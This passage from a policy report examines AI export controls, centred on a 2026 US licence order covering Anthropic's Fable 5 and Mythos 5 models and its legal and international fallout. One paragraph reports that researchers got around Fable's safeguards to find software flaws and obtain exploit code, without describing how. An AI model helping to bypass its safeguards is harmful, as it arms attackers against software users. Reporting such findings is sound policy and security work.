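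Barnett recommends that governments act early, because nobody knows how many untracked chips or how much algorithmic progress would be too much. Given the same uncertainty, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* instead recommends that governments combine computing limits with controls on access to finished models, because it predicts that people will find ways around any single control.

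### The licence requirement for Anthropic's models

The United States tried to control models directly in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

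Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, attackers could get most of what the order withheld elsewhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that the same standard would halt almost all new releases by leading developers.

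The government lifted the requirement in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he told Anthropic that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more requests that are harmless.

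In those 18 days, Washington gained more influence over Anthropic's models than years of chip controls had given it over any developer's. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious misuse and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended work that had begun before the order. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

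The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to every foreigner. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export, although BIS had advised since 2009 that remote access to software generally was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the model never leaves American servers and that foreign users receive only its capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* blames such improvised uses of export controls on the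 lack of a comprehensive federal AI law.

A government order to a developer takes effect within hours, whereas a chip control takes months or years to affect what a country can train. An order can also address a specific danger, which a limit on chip speed cannot. But it works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The US government could not have withdrawn Kimi K3 this way, because anyone can download it, and Barnett notes that no one can yet verify that every copy of a model has been deleted.

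The order also gave other countries a reason to look for alternatives. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open model and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Japan's Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been a US ally for decades.

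Most countries would find a frontier model harder to replace than GPS, because they would need large numbers of chips that Washington also controls. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller countries can realistically run open models on their own computers and negotiate guaranteed access to American models, but cannot train models at the pace of the leaders. Running open models takes far fewer chips than training, so it would reduce Washington's hold over these countries without ending it. Relying on open models would also make them more dependent on China, whose companies publish the best ones and could stop doing so.
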